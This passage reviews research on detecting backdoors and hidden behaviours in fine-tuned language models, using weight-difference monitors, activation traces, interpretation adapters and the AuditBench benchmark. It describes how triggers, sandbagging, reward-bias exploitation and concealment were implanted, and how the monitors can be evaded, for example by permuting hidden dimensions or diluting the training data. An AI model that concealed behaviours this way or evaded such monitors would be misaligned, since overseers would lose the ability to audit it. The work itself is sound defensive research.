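For example, if the cosines for one direction have stayed between −0.12 and 0.15, a single token with a cosine of 0.31 is enough to raise a flag.

A backdoor should stand out this way even after full fine-tuning. If a matrix receives the same input v in every training step, each step changes it by a column times vᵀ, so the total change has rank one. A trigger comes close to this because it puts similar vectors into the matrix in every poisoned example. With an adapter of rank 20 or lower, the 20 directions also cover the whole update.

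The false alarm rate has a simple upper limit. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and receives another from the same source. The new input has a 1/n chance of setting the highest cosine for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

2t/n.

The monitor skips the last three of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, which leaves 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 ordinary chats, the limit is 2 × 1,160/45,000, or about 5%. In practice the monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which doubles the limit to about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, partly because the limit adds up the directions as if no two ever flagged the same input, and partly because of the tolerance of 0.01.

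The limit applies only while new inputs resemble the old ones. If a service suddenly gains users who write in another language, false alarms could become much more frequent.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and poisoned rewards

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama-2-7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They made the fully fine-tuned models themselves, and the LoRA models and those trained with poisoned reinforcement learning came from other researchers. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the monitor had flagged before and after the model wrote its answer.

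| Training | Trigger | Flagged before answer | Flagged after answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement of the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A mention of discussing OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
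| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% detection, which leaves out the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. They suggest that the monitor missed many attacks on this model because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats. They trained another LoRA model with three invented words as triggers. The share of attacks flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged after the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words explain only some of the missed attacks.

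The misses under full fine-tuning have a clearer cause. The results average over copies of each model saved at five points in training, and every miss came from a copy saved at step 100 or 200, before the backdoors became reliable at around step 250. In all 27 copies saved later, the monitor flagged every triggered input.

The slight apparent advantage for full fine-tuning may come from the training data, which differed between the two methods. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned models on the dataset that the LoRA models had used. Each cell gives the share flagged before and after the answer.

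| Trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning, same dataset | Full fine-tuning, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100%, 100% | 82%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Several together | 100%, 100% | 38%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| Any of several | 27%, 67% | 47%, 73% | 93%, 93% |

When LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same dataset, LoRA backdoors were easier to detect for two of the three kinds of trigger, by a wide margin when several triggers had to appear together. But the models fully fine-tuned on that dataset wrote incoherent text, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to the dataset's small size and uneven quality. Replacing the data changed the results more than switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either method generally makes backdoors easier to detect.

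The models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning are the most realistic of the three groups. The monitor compared them with the pretrained Llama-2-7B, so ΔW contained the effects of all their chat and safety training as well as the backdoor. In one model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A measure such as E₁, which uses only the strongest channel, would not reveal it.

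A simpler monitor that flags inputs with an unusually large activation difference did much worse on these five models. At a 2% false alarm rate on ordinary chats, it caught 12% to 97% of triggered requests. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those too.

### What the monitor can miss

The ranges have to come from chats that don't contain the trigger. If a trigger appears while the monitor is setting its ranges, the trigger's cosines become part of the normal range. Widening a range after each flag creates a similar risk, because the monitor could then miss a second use of the same trigger. An operator could avoid this by leaving flagged inputs out of the ranges, but this would lead to more repeated false alarms.

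The monitor also depends on the reference model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the directions from the full fine-tuned weights instead of ΔW. At a false alarm rate of about 10%, the monitor then caught every attack in two of the five reinforcement-learning models, 43% and 45% in two others, and 7% in the last, which is worse than random guessing. The strongest directions of the full weights mostly reflect pretraining, so whether a backdoor appears among them seems to depend on chance.

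An attacker who knows about the monitor could reorder the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions, which would leave its behaviour unchanged but make the weight difference meaningless. This is easy to notice because the difference becomes very large. Other evasions may be harder to notice, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method does not resist deliberate attacks.

### Unlearned topics and ordinary chat models

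The same monitor can detect questions about topics that a developer tried to make a model forget, a process called unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan set the normal ranges using chats filtered to exclude the topic.

| Model | Unlearned material | Flagged after answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% | 0.7% |
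| Llama-3-8B | Harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

When a direction raises a flag, the monitor can also subtract the activation's component along that direction. In Zephyr, unlearning had reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and this intervention raised it to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the lost accuracy. (The paper describes this as 77% of the original performance.) For this result, Zhong and Raghunathan had to narrow the normal ranges until the monitor flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. At a false alarm rate of 0.9%, accuracy rose only to 39.7%. Evidently, much of the knowledge had remained in the model, and the top directions of ΔW contained part of what suppressed it. The intervention did not restore correct answers about Harry Potter.

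Another test used ordinary chat models, whose training covered many subjects. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and collected the chats with the most extreme cosines along each direction. A language model then summarised what those chats had in common. Its summaries mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 new prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

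So an inspector can use the weight difference to find a real habit even after broad training, but the coverage is incomplete. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled concerned politics, yet no summary for OLMo mentioned politics. The search also finds only behaviour that occurs in the sampled chats, so it misses a backdoor if nobody in them uses the trigger.

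### Reading the difference on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the middle-layer activation difference across the texts, which gave five vectors per model.

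They interpreted these vectors in two ways. First, they inserted a vector into the model while it processed a prompt that repeats words, and recorded which words it predicted next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the model. Second, they added the vector to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. A model that had acquired a preference for cats then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about coffee for cat lovers.

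Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the model that loved cats. GPT-5 acted as an investigator and had to work out what each model's training was about. It could question both the fine-tuned model and the original a fixed number of times. Another language model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5.

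| What the investigator had | Broad subject identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped far more than extra questions did. The paper's claim that the differences make the investigator over 30 times better at finding specific details comes from the 30% and 1% in the last column. Even with the differences, the investigator missed most of the details in about two thirds of the models.

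Full fine-tuning leaves the traces too. Most of the 33 models used LoRA, so Minder and colleagues used full fine-tuning to retrain three small models on three sets of false facts. The traces were slightly stronger than with LoRA. In one fully fine-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, they could read relevant words from the activations without subtracting the original model's activations.

Using the wrong reference model also did little harm here. Minder and colleagues compared ten of the fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained base model instead of the original chat model. The traces were weaker, but the investigator did about equally well, even though the comparison now also included all the changes from chat training.

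### Do realistic models leave such traces?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by moving all its activations towards cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the shift helped only on the fine-tuning data.

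Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the reason for such a shift. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts. Adding 4,000 already weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of synthetic documents and web texts, the investigator's average grade was at most 2 for every model. The models usually still learned the false facts, though somewhat less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared with only 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

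The result was less clear for models trained on harmful advice. Mixing unrelated chats into the training data weakened the traces, but the investigator still did better with the traces than with 50 questions alone. The models also remained misaligned, so the harmful behaviour did not depend on training only on harmful advice.

Broader training left weaker traces or none. Comparing three chat models with their pretrained versions revealed almost nothing relevant to chat training. In three models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images, the traces were faint but still helped the investigator in some cases.

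These results weaken the case for using activation differences to audit a commercial chat model. The method should work better on small adapters trained on one subject, as many published adapters are. But an attacker could hide the subject by adding ordinary text to the training data. The same caution applies to the crosscoder study by Kassem and colleagues, which used similar narrowly trained models.

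None of the 33 models had a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary text might have little effect on an average over such text, so success on these models is weak evidence that the method would detect backdoors.

### Training a model to describe the change

A model can also learn to answer questions about its own fine-tuning. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first train thousands of versions of one model, each with a known change ΔWᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter that works with all of them. When the adapter is attached to version i, the weights are

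W + ΔWᵢ + (α/r)BA.

Training adjusts only A and B, which are the same for every i, so that each version correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" To inspect a new model, one attaches the adapter and asks the same question.

In the main test, each version of a model had a rank-1 update that made it mention a favourite topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A language model scored each answer about the topic from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (a match). The average was between 4.1 and 4.8 for the five models they tried. Without the adapter, the models scored at most 1.2 when asked directly about their topic.

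The training set has to be large. In Qwen3-4B, the average score was 1.6 with 18 training versions, 3.2 with 72 and 4.5 with 582. Each version cost less than three cents to train, so training hundreds of them is affordable for small models.

The adapter described hidden topics without needing the trigger, and it worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had not appeared in its training. But it could not identify the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained a separate adapter to name the three digits, but it failed on all 100 test versions of each of the five models. They suggest that finding an input that activates a behaviour is harder than describing the behaviour, much as a password is hard to recover from the code that checks it.

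### From rank 1 to full fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter for hidden topics only on rank-1 updates, then tested it on models trained at higher ranks and with full fine-tuning. For comparison, they had another language model guess the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, asked with or without the trigger.

| Model and test versions | With the adapter | 20 questions, no trigger | 20 questions with trigger |
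|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rank 1 | 4.76 | 1.38 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, rank 64 | 4.79 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, full | 2.75 | 1.39 | 4.53 |
| Gemma3-4B, rank 1 | 4.82 | 1.55 | 4.62 |
| Gemma3-4B, rank 64 | 4.88 | 1.48 | 4.72 |
| Gemma3-4B, full | 4.58 | 1.55 | 4.68 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 64 made no clear difference in either model. Full fine-tuning made little difference in Gemma but greatly lowered the scores in Qwen, where 43 of the 100 descriptions received the lowest score and 31 the highest. A higher-rank adapter did not help.

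Weaker learning may explain part of the drop. When Goel and colleagues asked Qwen a single question with the trigger, the topic was much less evident after full fine-tuning (1.88) than after rank-1 training (3.28). But asking 20 questions with the trigger still revealed the topic in most cases, so the behaviour was usually present and the adapter often failed to report it. An adapter also trained on fully fine-tuned versions might do better.

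The more serious limitation is that an adapter trained to report one kind of change does badly on another. In a second test, each version had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and a new adapter was trained to produce the headline. It scored 4.2 in Qwen and 4.6 in Gemma. The adapter for hidden topics scored only 1.25 and 1.08 on headlines, and the adapter for headlines did equally badly on topics. An inspector would therefore need to know what kind of change to look for, which makes the method much less useful.

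### Introspection adapters and AuditBench

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this limitation with more varied training and a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team created nearly 700 LoRA versions of this model in eight categories, including odd habits, backdoors, harmful and harmless roles, and sandbagging (deliberately performing below the model's ability). Some versions had distracting habits alongside a harmful one, and others had learned mostly from ordinary chats with a few examples of the intended behaviour mixed in.

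The first stage of training is the same as in Diff Interpretation Tuning. The second uses DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. A language model scores, from 1 to 10, the adapter's descriptions of versions that the adapter was not trained on. In each DPO pair, the preferred description scores at least 7 and the other scores at least two points lower. Shenoy and colleagues also tried to remove cues like those Minder and colleagues had found, for example by adding generic chats and examples with the wrong trigger.

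The main test was AuditBench, a benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from synthetic documents, and all four were then trained not to admit it. An investigating agent examines each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

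| Investigator's tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 59% |
| Best other tool | 53% |
| Best other tool that uses the model's internals | 44% |

The lead over the best other tool is modest, and allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly lenient. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%). The investigator succeeded less often, which suggests that correct descriptions were often hard to distinguish from incorrect ones.

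AuditBench is a better test of realism than the hidden-topic experiment, because the models had training to resist questioning and the adapter had not learned from models like them. It is still a collection of models with one implanted behaviour each. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models that differed more from its training:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The correct behaviour was among the adapter's top five descriptions in 58% of runs, though the descriptions did not mention the cipher.
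- One model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The adapter made it admit 16 of them, compared with 2 without the adapter, but not the overall aim of getting high scores.
- Two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise hid their abilities. With an adapter that had also learned from sandbagging models, 33% of their answers mentioned sandbagging, compared with 16% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

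The sandbagging result is weak evidence about any single model, because false reports were half as common as true ones. In the original exercise, however, ten other detection methods had failed to identify the two models reliably.

Larger models described themselves more accurately. Accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 38% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% in one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

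An inspector may also need to know about behaviour that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on new versions of two AuditBench models, without ever teaching the adapters to report the original hidden behaviour. The adapters revealed it in 8% and 10% of answers. When the same behaviours came from later fine-tuning, the rates were 26% and 22%, not necessarily in the same order. An inspector can therefore still find a flaw that was present before the adapter's training, but would have to ask more often.
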